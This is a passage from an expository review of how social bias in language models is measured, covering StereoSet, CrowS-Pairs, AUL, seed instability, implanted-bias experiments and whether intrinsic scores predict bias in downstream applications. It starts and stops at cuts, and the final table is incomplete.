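Kurita and colleagues also looked for effects in an application, using a data set of Wikipedia passages where the task is to determine whether a pronoun refers to one of two named people or to neither. Their system fed BERT's vectors into a small neural network. The training data had 1,000 pronouns of each gender, and slightly more male pronouns (103) than female ones (98) referred to neither person. The system nevertheless gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones (p = 0.007).

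To link this to the bias score, they sorted the passages into 20 topics and scored each topic's most prominent words in the template "[target] are interested in [attribute]", with "men" and "women" as targets. The more a passage's topics leaned towards men, the more likely the system was to leave a female pronoun without a referent. In the introduction, they describe the two as highly correlated, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.207. The p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ reflects the large number of passages. That correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in the rankings, so the score is of little use for predicting the result on any single passage. Results from one system on one task also can't establish a general link.

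### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Templates are artificial and need predefined attribute lists. Two datasets from 2020 instead use sentences written by American crowdworkers.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains 16,995 items about 321 terms for genders, professions, races and religions. Half of the items are sentences with a blank and three options for filling it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The other half give an opening sentence and three options for the sentence that follows.

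The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and 50 is ideal. The language modelling score, lms, is the percentage in which a meaningful option beats the unrelated one, and 100 is ideal. The unrelated option is useful because a model that guesses at random would otherwise look perfectly fair. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two scores as

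icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

On the test set, the smallest GPT-2 had an lms of 83.6 and an ss of 56.4, which gives an icat of 73.0. The largest version tested was better at language (lms 88.3) but more stereotyped (ss 60.1), and its icat was 70.5. The scores for individual groups are sometimes hard to explain. A combination of three models leaned slightly against the stereotypes for "Muslim", although "terrorist" appears in 20% of the stereotypes for that term.

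Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, change the group instead of the attribute. Each of their 1,508 items is a pair of sentences, one about a historically disadvantaged group in the United States and one about an advantaged group. In "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend", only the name and the pronoun differ. Comparing the probabilities of the names would mostly show that "John" is more common, so Nangia and colleagues score only the words that the sentences share:

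score(S) = sum of ln P(u | all the other words in S) over all unchanged words u

CrowS-Pairs hides the words that both sentences in a pair share, one at a time, and leaves the words that name the group visible. It then adds up the log probabilities the model gives the hidden words. This sum is called a pseudo-log-likelihood because it only approximates the log probability of all the shared words together. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence gets the higher sum, and the ideal is 50. BERT scored 60.5, RoBERTa 64.1 and ALBERT, another BERT variant, 67.0.

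CrowS-Pairs measures how a group word changes the probability of the rest of the sentence, whereas Kurita's score measures how an attribute changes the probability of a group word. The two measurements would agree if all of a model's predictions came from one consistent set of probabilities. In the earlier example, "programmer" would then be three times as likely with "he" as with "she", a log ratio of ln 3, or 1.10. BERT predicts each hidden word separately, so the two measurements may not agree.

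### Flaws in the test sentences

Crowdworkers judged 80% of a sample from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of a sample from StereoSet to be valid. But Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined 100 items from each set and judged only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items, 6% of StereoSet's fill-in items and none of its follow-up items to be free of flaws.

The title comes from a StereoSet item that is supposed to be about race. It opens with "I really like Norweigan salmon" (misspelled), and the model must choose between two sentences about an exchange student, who is a star either in art shows or on the football team. Other items have different faults:

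- "Vince was poor / rich so he had very little money" tests logic, since only one version makes sense.
- "The construction worker's wheelbarrow / wheelchair got stuck in the gravel" mostly tests which words occur together.
- "The mother was caring / mean" cannot capture the belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, because StereoSet never changes the group.
- CrowS-Pairs replaces "poor" with "white" 18 times, although these are not alternatives to each other.

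The two audits used different standards. The crowdworkers judged whether a stereotype was present and which sentence was more stereotypical, while Blodgett and colleagues counted every flaw, including typing errors. But ignoring basic errors of spelling, grammar and consistency raises their figures only to between 7% and 10%, so careless editing doesn't explain most of the problems.

They also question whether 50% is the ideal score. The items in both data sets aren't balanced so that an unbiased model would score 50%, and some statements are so demeaning that a model should give them a low probability for every group. Ranking two sentences also doesn't show whether the model would ever produce either of them.

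Both collections remain standard tests. *RobustDebias* (2026) acknowledges the criticisms of CrowS-Pairs but includes it because of its "continued widespread use".

### What control groups reveal

*In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) argues that better sentences would not be enough. It adds the kind of control that the comparison on BERT lacked. If a StereoSet item tests whether a model prefers "lazy" or "diligent" in a sentence about women, the paper repeats the test with a sentence about men. A preference that comes from a stereotype about women should weaken or disappear when the sentence is about men.

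The preference for stereotypical words mostly remained after the group was swapped. RoBERTa chose the stereotypical word in 71% of the gender items, and in 64% after the gender was swapped. For race, the figures were 61% and 58%. Across the English sets and a new Slovak one, scores for the original and control groups correlated at 0.88 to 0.97. Among the items that counted as stereotypical, 30% to 47% had a higher score for the control group. Word frequency is part of the explanation, because "lazy" may be more common than "diligent".

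CrowS-Pairs already compares two groups, so Pikuliak and colleagues changed the attribute instead, for example from "Women / Men are really weak" to "Women / Men are really strong". The scores of the original and control pairs again correlated, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.89. Negating the stereotype hardly changed the average score, which went from 0.32 to 0.28, though both figures have wide margins of error.

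Their own score is the preference for the stereotypical word in the original group minus the same preference in the control group. Like WEAT, it compares two groups on two attributes. The score was clearly above 0 for all the English sets, so RoBERTa seems to have some of the biases that StereoSet was built to find. But the two scores agreed on the direction of bias for only 54% to 62% of the English items. StereoSet's overall finding that a model is biased can therefore be correct even if its results for many individual items are wrong.

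### Scoring words that the model can see

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, object to the masks themselves. Hiding a word removes information, and it can leave a model with little chance of predicting the right one. BERT's top predictions matched one of StereoSet's two options in only 2.2% of cases. Their All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL) gives the model the complete sentence and averages the log probabilities of all its words:

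AUL(S) = (1 / number of tokens) × sum of ln P(w | S) over all tokens w in S

The model could copy each word from its input, but BERT predicted only 83% of the tokens in CrowS-Pairs correctly, and 70% when the words were in random order. So the predictions depend on whether the sentence makes sense. A second version, AULA, gives more weight to tokens that receive more of the model's attention. The table lists the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scored higher.

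| Model | CrowS-Pairs, original | CrowS-Pairs, AUL | StereoSet, original | StereoSet, AUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.6 | 52.9 | 57.3 | 50.3 |
| RoBERTa | 65.5 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| ALBERT | 60.4 | 53.3 | 58.9 | 58.1 |

Kaneko and Bollegala infer that the older scores overestimate bias, but their reasons are weaker than their figures make them seem. They cite models' low accuracy on StereoSet, which is to be expected because hundreds of words can complete "The chess player was ___". They also argue that frequent group words distort the results, and they support this with an experiment that hides every word in a sentence. But that experiment scores the group words themselves, which CrowS-Pairs deliberately leaves out of its score and AUL adds back.

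A comparison with people gives better evidence for AUL and AULA, which agreed more closely than the older scores with annotators' judgments of whether a sentence pair expresses a bias. But the annotators judged the sentences, not the model. Kurita's method looked better than WEAT because it found more bias, and AUL is supposed to be better because it finds less. Neither result shows that the method is better without independent evidence of how biased the model is.

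### Models that predict the next token

Generative models such as GPT-2 and Llama predict each word only from the words before it. In "___ is a programmer", showing the occupation therefore can't change the probability GPT-2 gives to "he" in the blank, so Kurita's score would always be 0.

One solution is to reverse the direction and have the model predict the attribute after the group word. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) does this, using a neutral word in place of the mask to get the baseline. The baseline cancels when two groups are compared, which leaves ln P("programmer" after "He is a") minus ln P("programmer" after "She is a"). This method works only if the attribute comes last.

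CrowS-Pairs is harder to adapt because its group words can be anywhere in the sentence. Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute their score for next-token models and left it to future work. *MASCRDM* (2026) instead adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens, including the group words. If a model gives "John" a probability of 0.01 at the start of a sentence and "Shaniqua" 0.00001, the sentence about John starts with an advantage of ln 1,000 = 6.9. Even if the rest of the sentence is three times as likely after "Shaniqua", that offsets only ln 3 = 1.1. The frequency of the names then decides the result, which the original score was meant to prevent. Since most of the stereotypical sentences are about the disadvantaged group, rare names would tend to make a model look less biased than it is.

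StereoSet's method for GPT-2 averages the log probability over the tokens of the full sentence, so that longer words are not at a disadvantage. This worked poorly for the follow-up sentences, so Nadeem and colleagues scored those with an extra classifier trained on GPT-2's vectors. These scores partly reflect the classifier's own training. Long words also cause problems in masked models. If a rare name is split into several tokens and the researcher hides only one, the model can predict it from the others. *AmchiBias* (2026) therefore also hides the later tokens of the same word.

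Comparisons between autoregressive and masked models need care because the two may be scored differently. *AfriStereo* (2025) scores Llama and GPT-2 by next-token probabilities but FinBERT, a masked model, by pseudo-log-likelihood, so a difference between FinBERT's results and the others' could come from the scoring rather than the models.

Most of these methods also lack WEAT's second comparison, as Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Minimal Pair*. With Llama-3.1-8B, they computed the average log probability per token of an attribute after each group word:

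| | Good at math | Bad at math |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |
| Difference | −0.33 | −0.48 |

Someone who tested only the first attribute would conclude that the model associates girls with being good at math, and someone who tested only the second would conclude that it associates them with being bad at it. This happens because both phrases are more likely after "Girls". Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15, a slight association of boys with being good at math. Across nine model configurations and four languages, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes gave such contradictory results when each attribute was tested alone.

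Positive and negative scores would cancel in an average over many stereotypes, so Stepanova and colleagues also propose an unsigned measure. It treats the two attributes as the only possible continuations and calculates their mutual information with the group, which is how much knowing the group helps to predict the attribute. In this example, "good" has a probability of 0.527 after "Boys" and 0.490 after "Girls", so the mutual information is about 0.001 bits, where 1 bit would mean that the group completely determines the attribute. The unsigned measure suits comparisons between models, but it doesn't show which group the stereotype favours.

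Many commercial chatbots return only text, without the probabilities that these scores need. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) therefore asked recent models which of StereoSet's three options "most people would consider typical". They acknowledge that this wording may measure knowledge of stereotypes more than bias. Six models chose the stereotype in 70% to 80% of their answers to 50 fill-in items. Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the share by up to nine percentage points. DeepSeek v3.2 chose the stereotype 13 points more often when the prompt described an observer unlike the people in question.

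## Whether the redesigned tests agree and give stable results

Running a redesigned test on a model whose bias is already known is a stronger check than seeing whether it finds more or less bias than WEAT, since neither result would make it a better test. Without such a model, different versions of the test should at least give roughly the same results on the same model, and each should give similar results when repeated. If they don't, the cause may be a coding mistake, random variation, or a difference in what the versions measure.

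### Four methods on the same models

Husse and Spitz compared the methods most directly. They ran four methods on eight tests: SEAT, Tan and Celis's version of SEAT that uses the word's own vector, CEAT, and the log probability bias score. Five tests came from earlier lists: flowers and insects, race, career and family, mental and physical disease, and men's and women's names with occupations. Two concerned stereotypes of Black women, and a new one compared recommended and discouraged phrases about disability, such as "a person with epilepsy" and "an epileptic person". They tested ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 and the smallest versions of OPT and BLOOM, two open generative models from 2022. Of these models, the log probability score works only on BERT.

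Husse and Spitz first tried to reproduce the published scores. They then varied four choices on which the original studies differed: names or group terms, templates or Reddit comments, word or sentence vectors, and cosines or probabilities. The table lists each published score first and theirs second.

| Model and test | SEAT (sentence vector) | Word's own vector | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, flowers/insects | 0.42 → 1.18 | 0.01 → 1.24 | 1.35 → 1.32 |
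| ELMo, race | −0.38 → 0.37 | −0.02 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.46 |
| ELMo, career/family | −0.38 → 1.38 | −0.10 → 1.41 | 1.31 → 1.43 |
| BERT, flowers/insects | 0.30 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 1.08 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| BERT, race | 0.02 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.81 | 0.31 → 0.20 |
| BERT, career/family | −0.34 → 1.05 | 0.67 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.35 |

### The ELMo error and the two sizes of BERT

The ELMo rows changed because of the coding error. ELMo's software takes a list of words, but the SEAT code gave it each sentence as a single string, so the software read the string as a list of characters and computed a vector for each one. Tan and Celis built on this code, so their study has the same error. CEAT used separate code and was not affected.

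With the error fixed, the three methods give ELMo almost the same career/family score (1.38, 1.41 and 1.43). ELMo had looked like the least biased model in Tan and Celis's study, but after the fix it had the most significant scores of the five models. The flowers and insects control could have exposed the problem in 2019, when May and colleagues got −0.03 for ELMo on isolated words, compared with 1.50 for GloVe.

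May and colleagues' printed table gives BERT a score of 0.62 for flowers and insects, but Husse and Spitz list the original score as 0.30. The printed score is for the larger BERT, and Husse and Spitz used the smaller one, so comparing 0.62 with 0.93 would mix two models. The 0.30 probably comes from a supplementary file in which May and colleagues reported results for the smaller model.

The like-for-like comparison is more worrying. The smaller BERT's career/family score went from −0.34 to 1.05, nearly as large a change as the ELMo error caused. Tan and Celis had reported −0.74 for the same vector. Husse and Spitz call the BERT results "slightly diverging" and suggest that their cleaned-up templates and variations in the model explain the difference. If they are right, tidying a few bland sentences can change a score that goes against the stereotype into a large one that matches it.

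GPT-2's scores with the word's own vector also changed a great deal, for example from 0.77 to −0.90 on the mental and physical disease test, and Husse and Spitz could only guess why. CEAT was the easiest to reproduce. Husse and Spitz say its scores changed "marginally", but some changes were larger than that. GPT-2's career/family score fell from 0.34 to 0.03, and its score on one test about Black women changed from −0.19 to 0.48. Husse and Spitz attribute the second change to their use of full compound words such as "fried-chicken", which Guo and Caliskan had shortened to "chicken".

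### How well the methods agree

For each model, Husse and Spitz correlated the methods' scores across the eight tests. A high correlation means that two methods rate the same biases as strong and the same ones as weak.

| Methods compared | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT and word's own vector | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| SEAT and CEAT | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
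| Word's own vector and CEAT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

For BERT, the log probability score correlated at 0.23 with SEAT, −0.14 with the score based on the word's own vector, and −0.12 with CEAT. When Husse and Spitz kept only significant scores, its correlations with SEAT and CEAT rose to 0.77 and 0.73, but these correlations rest on even fewer data points.

Eight tests are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for BERT's −0.44 runs from about −0.87 to 0.38. The two tests about Black women also overlap, since they use the same names and one list of stereotypes is a shortened version of the other. On these two tests, BERT scores −0.53 and −0.54 with the sentence vector but 1.49 and 1.38 with the word's own vector. Without them, the correlation over the other six tests is 0.43, so the negative correlation comes from the vectors' opposite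 results on one stereotype.

Husse and Spitz conclude that the methods are not robust, because small differences in design produce different scores. They also conclude that the field is in a better state than it seemed, because published results become more alike once the errors are corrected. The ELMo results are good evidence for this second conclusion, but the BERT results are much weaker evidence, because the methods still disagree on BERT and no known error explains why.

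### Which choices change the scores

Replacing names with group terms lowered BERT's career/family score from 1.05 to 0.18 with the sentence vector and from 1.00 to 0.38 with the log probability score. On the occupation test, the two sets of words gave more similar scores (0.48 and 0.76 with the sentence vector, 0.95 and 0.87 with log probabilities). Husse and Spitz recommend group terms for gender because they work about as well as names and carry less information about ethnicity. Of these two tests, only the occupation test supports that recommendation.

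Replacing templates with Reddit comments usually made the scores smaller. For example, OPT's score for flowers and insects, measured with the sentence vector, dropped from 1.37 to 0.29. But more results were statistically significant with Reddit comments, and Husse and Spitz suggest that real text makes subtle biases easier to detect. Sample size could explain this just as well, because they used 1,000 comments per word, compared with a handful of templates, and SEAT's permutation test counts every sentence as separate evidence.

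They report that using the vector of a split word's first piece, its last piece or the average of all its pieces makes no difference. This is roughly true for BERT on the older tests, but on the longer test about Black women, BERT scores 1.36 with the first piece, 0.09 with the last and 1.49 with the average. Rare names are split into more pieces than common ones, so this choice matters most in the tests about minority groups.

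The log probability score was hard to reproduce even on BERT. Kurita and colleagues had replaced the lists of flowers and insects with "flower", "flowers", "insect" and "insects". Husse and Spitz used the same short lists but followed a comment in the original code and changed the attribute nouns to adjectives where they could, so "The spider is love" became "The spider is lovable". The flower/insect score fell from 0.87 to 0.41 and was no longer significant. It was 0.63 and significant with the original nouns, and 0.09 with the full lists. The career/family score fell from about 1.1 to 0.54 with the short lists but was 1.00 with the full set of names.

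Husse and Spitz reject the grammatical argument for the short lists, since "This tulip is nice" is no less grammatical than "This flower is nice". Rare words are probably the real difficulty. When they applied the log probability score to Reddit comments with the full word lists, five of the eight tests gave no result at all, because some probabilities were too small for the program to represent. (Working with logarithms throughout should avoid this, but it would not make BERT's predictions for rare words any more meaningful.)

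### Agreement across templates, vectors and models

In the experiment with 20 random subsets of occupations, Delobelle and colleagues also compared the scores from "This is the ___" with those from ten other templates. With the start marker's vector, the correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.67. With the inserted word's vector, they were between 0.63 and 0.97 for the other seven SEAT templates, but only 0.23 and −0.10 for the sentences about an engineer and a nurse. Bland templates thus agree fairly well with each other if the researcher uses the inserted word's vector, but they don't predict the result in a sentence with real content.

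They also compared six ways to get a vector for a word. The four that use the word's own subword tokens, with or without a template, correlated with each other at 0.69 to 0.90. The method that uses the start token in a template correlated with these four at only 0.45 to 0.59.

In a third comparison, Delobelle and colleagues applied whole methods to five models: two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, a compressed BERT and a multilingual one. SEAT and the version with the word's own vector correlated at 0.81, although Husse and Spitz found −0.44 for the same pair on BERT. Delobelle and colleagues were testing whether the methods rank models in the same order, but Husse and Spitz were comparing rankings of biases within one model. The log probability score correlated negatively with all three embedding methods in the five-model comparison, at −0.14 to −0.49. With five models, though, a correlation has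 to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

The two papers appeared in the same year and give nearly opposite advice. Delobelle and colleagues mainly recommend measures that avoid embeddings, such as the log probability score, because the results then don't vary with the choice of vector. Husse and Spitz consider the cosine methods more reliable because the log probability score depends so much on the word list. Both objections are sound, so neither type of method can be the standard for judging the other.

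Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki report more encouraging results in *Evaluating Labor Market Biases Reflected in German Word Embeddings*. They ran nine German word lists through WEAT on static embeddings and SEAT on a German BERT. The two tests agreed on whether the result was significant for all nine lists, and the effect sizes in the paper's results table correlate at 0.80. Several lists came from a workshop where German speakers named biases they knew from the labour market. The two models share some training data and some of the lists overlap, so the agreement is probably weaker evidence than it looks, but it would be hard to explain if SEAT scores were pure noise.

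### Training the same model again

A random seed determines the numbers a language model starts training from and the order in which it reads its texts. Researchers usually consider the choice of seed unimportant. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, trained five copies of the smaller BERT and five of the larger, changing only the seed. After further training, the copies did almost equally well on ordinary tasks. For example, the smaller ones averaged 91.2% on judging whether film reviews were positive, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

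Aribandi and colleagues found that SEAT scores were much less stable than measures based on probabilities. On some tests, changing a model's random seed could change the sign of the effect size or whether the result was significant. They also clustered the test sentences by their vectors. Sentences for supposedly opposite concepts often failed to form separate clusters, which supports May and colleagues' suspicion that the word sets are not coherent concepts for these models. Aribandi and colleagues think SEAT is less stable because training rewards correct predictions and does not directly constrain the directions of sentence vectors.

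The probability measures varied too, mostly in their scores for individual categories of bias. The smaller BERT averaged 57.1 on CrowS-Pairs with a standard deviation of 2.8, but on the items about religion it averaged 68.9 with a standard deviation of 8.0. On StereoSet's religion items the same models averaged 51.8, close to neutral. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) also found that category scores varied more than overall scores in more recent language models. The overall CrowS-Pairs score differed by 3.94 points between seeds, but the score for physical appearance differed by 19.44.

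Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, measured BERT's gender bias for each of 923 professions by dividing the probability of "he" by that of "she" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse". These ratios correlated at only about 0.60 between training runs with different seeds, and they kept changing late in training, after the model's predictions had stopped noticeably improving. Correcting for the pronouns' prior probabilities, as Kurita and colleagues do, made the fluctuations differ more between seeds, because the correction relies on a single template that is itself unstable.

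Static embeddings seem steadier in this respect. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* trained 32 static embeddings for each combination of corpus and method, using different random seeds, and most words' gender scores agreed acceptably across seeds. In one of these sets of 32, only 0.01% of 10,000 common words had a reliability below 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement.

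This variation may not all be measurement error, because SEAT gives the same effect size every time on the same finished model. Changing the seed changes the model, and its bias may really change too. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides evidence of this from an application. It used copies of BERT with different seeds to build systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how far they relied on occupational stereotypes. The average bias score per copy was 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice the 0.05 expected if the seed of the original training made no difference. A good bias test should therefore give these copies different scores. Aribandi and colleagues did not check whether the copies with high SEAT scores also behaved in a more biased way.

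### Putting the bias in deliberately

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by training a known bias into a model and checking whether the tests find it. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, did this with BERT in four steps:

1. Assign each of 100 occupations a random mix of genders, ethnicities and religions. A nurse might be mostly male in one version and mostly female in another, so the model's existing stereotypes are no help.
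2. Generate 29,800 sentences that follow these proportions, using 165 templates.
3. Train BERT on them, with 16 different sets of proportions and five training runs for each.
4. Apply the bias measures to new templates and correlate the scores with the proportions in the training sentences.

For gender, SEAT's effect size correlated at 0.64 with the implanted bias, as did BERT's own predictions of the missing gender word. RIPA, the inner-product measure designed to replace WEAT, correlated at only 0.37. SEAT's effect size had some advantage, because Schröder and colleagues used the implanted proportions, with some random error added, to sort the occupations into stereotypically male and female groups. But SEAT's association scores for single occupations don't need this sorting, and they also correlated at 0.64.

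The results for ethnicity and religion were much worse. SEAT can compare only two groups, so Schröder and colleagues used a generalised version for the five ethnic and four religious groups. Its scores correlated with the implanted bias at 0.23 for ethnicity and 0.29 for religion, while BERT's own predictions correlated at 0.67 and 0.65. The model therefore had the bias, but the cosine measure mostly failed to detect it.

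SEAT was also the least repeatable measure. Between models trained on the same proportions, its scores for single occupations differed by 136% on average, compared with 36% for RIPA and 29% for the model's predictions. SEAT's scores also often changed sign. Percentage differences exaggerate the instability of scores close to 0, as SEAT's were. A measure can follow a pattern across many occupations and models while being unreliable for any one of them. If this is true of SEAT, it would be usable for comparing large groups of models but not for certifying a single one.

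Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, implanted a different kind of bias by training 11 versions each of BERT and ALBERT on sentences that mentioned either men or women. The share of sentences that mentioned men rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They did this once with news and once with books, and correlated each bias measure's scores with that share.

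| Measure | BERT, news | BERT, books | ALBERT, news | ALBERT, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability bias score | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| StereoSet | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| AUL | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| AULA | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the log probability score does not accurately measure gender bias. But their procedure mainly changes how likely the model is to predict male or female words regardless of the sentence, and the log probability score subtracts exactly this general tendency, so a low correlation would be expected if the correction works. AUL and AULA, which two of the three researchers had proposed earlier, include the group words in their scores and so respond to how common those words are. With 11 models, the best correlation, 0.60, is only borderline significant.

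Gender bias means something different in each experiment. Schröder and colleagues changed which occupations go with which gender, while Kaneko and colleagues changed how common each gender is overall. A test can therefore detect one but not the other and still be valid.

### What a better protocol could fix

Coding mistakes are the easiest to prevent. The ELMo error lasted three years, but researchers would have caught it at once under a rule that a model must pass the flowers and insects control before anyone interprets its social bias scores. Publishing the code, the exact sentences and the model version would also help, since "BERT" alone can mean at least four different models.

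To deal with random variation, researchers can average over many templates, word lists and training runs, and report the spread along with the mean. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) includes alternative wordings and retraining in its checklist for new bias measures. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, found that the combined results from three seeds matched the original model's bias in more than two-thirds of cases.

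Averaging over seeds helps researchers evaluate a training method, such as a debiasing technique, but it does not help a company evaluate the one model it uses. Aribandi and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to limit their conclusions to the copy they tested.

Averaging doesn't help when two tests measure different things. For the stereotypes of Black women, BERT's scores of −0.53 and 1.49 average to 0.48, which describes neither vector. If a standard protocol required the word's own vector, published scores would agree more often. But that choice would still need a justification from outside the tests, such as evidence that this vector's scores predict how the model treats people.

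## Whether the scores predict bias in trained applications

WEAT and its successors are intrinsic measures, computed from a model's vectors or word predictions. Extrinsic measures compare how well a finished application works for different groups, for example how often a CV filter rejects qualified women and qualified men. Anyone who uses a WEAT score to choose or repair a model assumes that the intrinsic score predicts the extrinsic one. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found that a third of the papers on gender bias they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures. They argue that a filter that overlooks qualified women does clear harm, but that it is unclear what consequences follow when male names lie closer to "career" than female names do.

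### Making embeddings more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier research that confirmed this assumption, so they tested it on static embeddings. A correlation requires many embeddings with different amounts of bias, which they produced themselves:

1. Train an embedding with word2vec or with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences.
2. Make it less or more biased. One way is to delete sentences from the training text. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" lowers the bias, and deleting sentences like "She was a talented analyst" raises it. The other way is to adjust the finished vectors, for instance by pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart.
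3. Compute the WEAT effect size.
4. Train an application on the embedding and measure the gap between groups in precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct) and in recall (the share of true cases it finds).
5. Repeat this for many embeddings and correlate the effect sizes with the gaps.

One application was coreference resolution, which includes working out who a pronoun refers to. Its test set, WinoBias, has pairs of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she". A biased system does better on the stereotypical version. The other was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

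No correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the trained applications held across all tasks and languages. For coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. For English hate speech, the recall gap correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers had adjusted finished vectors and negatively when they had changed the training text. A lower WEAT score could therefore go with a smaller or a larger gap, depending on the method. In Spanish, there was no positive correlation for gender bias.

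Even the choice of embedding algorithm could reverse the application's bias. Precision was 10 points higher for English hate speech against men than against women with unmodified fastText vectors, but 4 points lower with unmodified word2vec vectors.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. But their English WEAT tests were about careers, mathematics and science, which have little to do with hate speech, so a low correlation could mean that the two measures concern different biases.

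### Matching the words

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with WEAT words matched to each task's data. For coreference, they ran WEAT on the occupations in WinoBias, with "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For hate speech, they took from the labelled tweets words typical of hateful tweets and words typical of each group. They added a racial comparison between tweets that sounded white and those that sounded African American. The table gives the range of rank correlations over 45 embeddings with different levels of bias.

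| Extrinsic measure | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the 2017 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Matching the words raised the correlation for coreference from almost none to very strong. (With the 2017 lists, even the moderate word2vec correlation from the earlier study did not reappear.) But Katô and Miyao also changed the words they used to make the embeddings more or less biased. In the matched condition, these were the WinoBias words and similar ones. In the other condition, they were words about careers, mathematics and the arts, so the changes may hardly have affected the occupations in WinoBias.

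The experiment shows that moving "secretary" towards "she" raises the WEAT score and also changes how a coreference system treats secretaries. This is good evidence that applications can depend on the cosine similarities that WEAT measures, but weaker evidence that WEAT could be used to pick the fairer of two embeddings from different companies, because those would differ in many other ways.

For hate speech, the correlations stayed small. Katô and Miyao had expected the detector to flag more tweets by African Americans when African American-sounding words lay closer to hateful words. Flagging more harmless tweets would lower precision, and catching more hateful ones would raise recall. They consider the results a poor match for this prediction. Yet all eight correlations for precision and recall with matched words have the sign they predicted, so there may be a weak link. They suggest that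 hate speech differs from coreference because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. WinoBias, by contrast, tests almost the same thing as the matched WEAT, namely which occupations go with "he".

Even when WEAT scores correlate strongly with bias in an application, a score of 0 doesn't mean the application is unbiased. When the matched WEAT score was 0, the coreference system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against using WEAT in place of WinoBias.

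### Nineteen contextual models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to 19 contextual models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They measured intrinsic bias with CEAT, StereoSet and a form of the log probability bias score.

For two of their extrinsic measures, they fine-tuned each model (trained it further on labelled examples) to detect toxic comments or hate speech, then compared how often it wrongly flagged harmless text about different groups. The other measures came from text that the models generated from the openings of Wikipedia sentences. Separate classifiers rated this text for toxicity, sentiment and stereotyping. Seven of the models were unsuitable for generating text, so these measures covered 12.

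For each measure, Cao and colleagues scored every group and used the variance between the groups as the measure of the model's bias. They correlated the variances from two measures across the models. The variance doesn't show which group is treated worse, so two measures can seem to agree even if a model's vectors link Muslims to unpleasant words while its generated text is harsher about Christians.

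CEAT's usual attribute words are about pleasantness, while most of the extrinsic measures in the comparison are about toxicity. Cao and colleagues therefore ran CEAT again with 20 toxic words, such as "stupid" and "garbage", and 20 opposites, such as "respect". The table lists the correlation for the usual words first, then for the toxic words.

| Extrinsic measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
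| Toxicity classifier | −0.12 / 0.04 | −0.06 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.42 |
| Hate speech classifier | −0.12 / 0.17 | −0.05 / 0.49 | 0.23 / 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 / 0.91 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 / −0.46 | 0.67 / −0.18 | −0.42 / 0.38 |

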